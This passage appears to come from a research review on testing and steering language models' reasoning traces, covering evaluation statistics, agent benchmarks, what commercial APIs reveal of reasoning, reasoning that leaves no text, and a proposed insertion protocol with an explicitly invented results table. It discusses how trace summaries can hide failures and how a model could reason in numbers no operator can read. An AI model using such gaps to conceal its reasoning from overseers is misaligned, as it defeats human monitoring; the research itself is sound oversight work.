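where SE is the standard error. If both scores have an interval of ±4.5 and r is 0.5, the interval for their difference is also ±4.5, compared with ±6.4 for an analysis that ignores the pairing. A difference of 5 points would stand out only in the paired analysis.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a way to avoid repeated runs. In his example of a true-or-false test, doing so means the model always gets right the questions it usually got right, and always gets the rest wrong. That triples the variance between questions. In a second example, it also changes the average score.

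Choosing the best of several settings can also inflate scores through luck. For instruction following, Cai and colleagues tried most of their steering methods with 15 combinations of layer and strength, then reported the best result on the same 200 questions they used to choose it. If all 15 had a true success rate of 40%, luck could raise the best score by as much as 6 points. Prompting won this test by more than 50 points, so the conclusion holds. For mathematics, where the margins were small, they guarded against this error by choosing the settings on 60 separate problems.

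### Old models and short tasks

Most experiments that write into a trace use mathematics, code or logic puzzles, because a program can check the answers. They also mostly use open models from 2024 and 2025, especially QwQ-32B, Qwen3 and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Such results can become outdated quickly. For example, compliance with instructions about the trace jumped between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-6 Astra.

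Researchers have tested several models from 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but mainly by varying instructions and effort settings. Scalena and colleagues, however, forced Gemma 4 to answer partway through its trace. A newer model may not recover from a planted error as QwQ-32B does.

There has been some work on agents, in InterruptBench, SteerSearch and RealControlBench. RealControlBench is recent, but its three models are older, have only 8 or 9 billion parameters, and were too weak to complete many of its 600 long conversations. Gemma-2-9B completed 3 without steering, 6 with a prompt and 7 with the best activation method. Llama-3.1-8B completed 18, 28 and 42 respectively. Llama's lead of 14 conversations for activation steering over prompting could be due to chance on an unpaired comparison, even before correcting for picking the best of five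 methods.

The benchmark does show why a test should continue past the first action, since stopping there would have favoured the worse method on Qwen3-8B. The activation method that did best on the first decision, narrowly ahead of prompting, fell well behind prompting once the user supplied the missing detail or tool. It got both steps right in only 16.3% of cases.

### What callers can see and change

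Outsiders once had more access to Claude's reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, describes tighter limits. No setting returns the raw trace. The caller gets a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newest models, no text at all. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which a caller who uses tools has to send back unchanged. On the newest models, changing an earlier message can invalidate the reasoning that follows it. Claude 4.6 and later models reject prefilling, in which the caller writes the beginning of the model's reply. Several recent models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

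OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a similar arrangement in which the caller can request a summary but not the raw reasoning. OpenAI passes the raw reasoning between requests in encrypted form. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's interface removes a piece of reasoning if the caller has edited anything before it. OpenAI describes such removals as a safeguard against distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's output.

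Google also returns reasoning in encrypted form. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, each step of thought contains an encrypted signature and an optional summary, which may be empty. Callers therefore have no original text to edit. This format doesn't determine whether they can begin the model's reply with their own text.

Anyone who runs one of OpenAI's open-weight models, however, can read and change its reasoning traces. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains where those traces appear. The table compares this access with what the commercial interfaces of Anthropic and OpenAI allow.

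| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions about the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions about the trace | Yes | Only through a summary |
| Effect of effort on length and accuracy | If the model has such a setting | Yes |
| Messages during a run | Yes, at a chosen token | OpenAI offers them, but not at a chosen token |
| Forcing an answer partway through | Yes | No |
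| Planting errors or guidance in the trace | Yes | No |
| Resampling from a chosen sentence | Yes | No |
| Steering activations | Yes | No |

A summary of a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for the full trace. If the model thinks in capitals as instructed but the summariser writes ordinary prose, a program that checks the summary will wrongly record a failure. The summary may also omit a forbidden word that the model used, so the program would miss a real failure. When only summaries are available, the public depends on the developer's own figures, such as those in the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

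A limit on output tokens doesn't reproduce a hard interrupt, which cuts the thinking short and makes the model answer from the partial trace. When a response reaches OpenAI's limit, the API stops it and marks it incomplete, sometimes before any visible answer, and the caller can't make the model answer from what it has produced so far. Anthropic's recent models don't accept a separate budget for thinking tokens, though callers can still adjust effort and cap total output.

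An outsider could paste a partial solution into a user message and ask the model to continue. This is a different test from inserting the solution into the model's own reasoning trace, because models can treat the same words differently in the two places.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

Even full access to the trace is of limited use if the model does the relevant work without writing it down, as it can for small steps. For example, a network can add 3 and 4 in a single pass and ignore a line in the trace that gives the wrong sum, without noting the error.

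A long problem needs more steps than a single pass allows, as Nwadike and colleagues argue, so the model has to store its results between passes. But the results need not be words. A system could pass a list of numbers from one step to the next for as long as a problem required, with no sentence for an operator to read or edit. According to Google's documentation, a thought step may lack a text summary when its content consists of "image latents", which are numerical representations of images. A current commercial format therefore already allows for thoughts with no text to display, though this doesn't show that Gemini solves word problems without text.

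If a model reasoned in numbers rather than text, researchers would have no equivalent of planting errors, inserting guidance or resampling sentences unless they learned to translate the numbers. Operators could still change the prompt, the time limit or the activations and measure how the answers change.

### A combined protocol

Current methods would allow a much better test on any open-weight model:

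1. Choose 200 problems that the model solves in 20% to 80% of runs, with altered numbers and more than one kind of task. Confirm the rates with fresh runs.
2. For each problem, keep one trace with a mistake and one correct trace.
3. Insert a correct, a wrong or a neutral sentence into both traces, in matching wording. Do this right after the critical step, a few steps later and just before the answer.
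4. In separate runs, put the same three sentences in the prompt and leave the trace alone.
5. Sample eight runs for every combination and group them by problem in the analysis.
6. Report accuracy and total tokens beside the control effect, along with the scorer's error rates.

This comes to 21 conditions and 33,600 runs per model, about a tenth as many runs per model as von Recum and colleagues generated. The table shows invented results for one position.

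| Inserted sentence | Right answers from faulty traces | Right answers from correct traces | Tokens after insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 30% | 92% | 400 |
| Correct | 75% | 93% | 420 |
| Wrong | 24% | 70% | 640 |

After subtracting the effect of a neutral sentence, the correct sentence raises the success rate of faulty runs by 45 points and the wrong one lowers the success rate of good runs by 22 points, so selectivity is 23 points. The wrong sentence also makes the runs 60% longer. If a new run with the correct sentence in its prompt succeeded 78% of the time but took 1,000 tokens, starting again would be slightly more accurate than correcting the faulty trace but would use more than twice as many tokens from that point on.

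None of the main experiments on inserted text combines all of these parts, though a less well-known one may. Von Recum and colleagues come close, but they used only problems their models had already solved. Li and Goyal tested helpful text on some problems and misleading text on others, and Zhang and colleagues inserted only false facts. RealControlBench has the prompt-only baseline but inserts no text. Only the developers of the newest closed models, or people they give access to, could run the whole protocol on those models.
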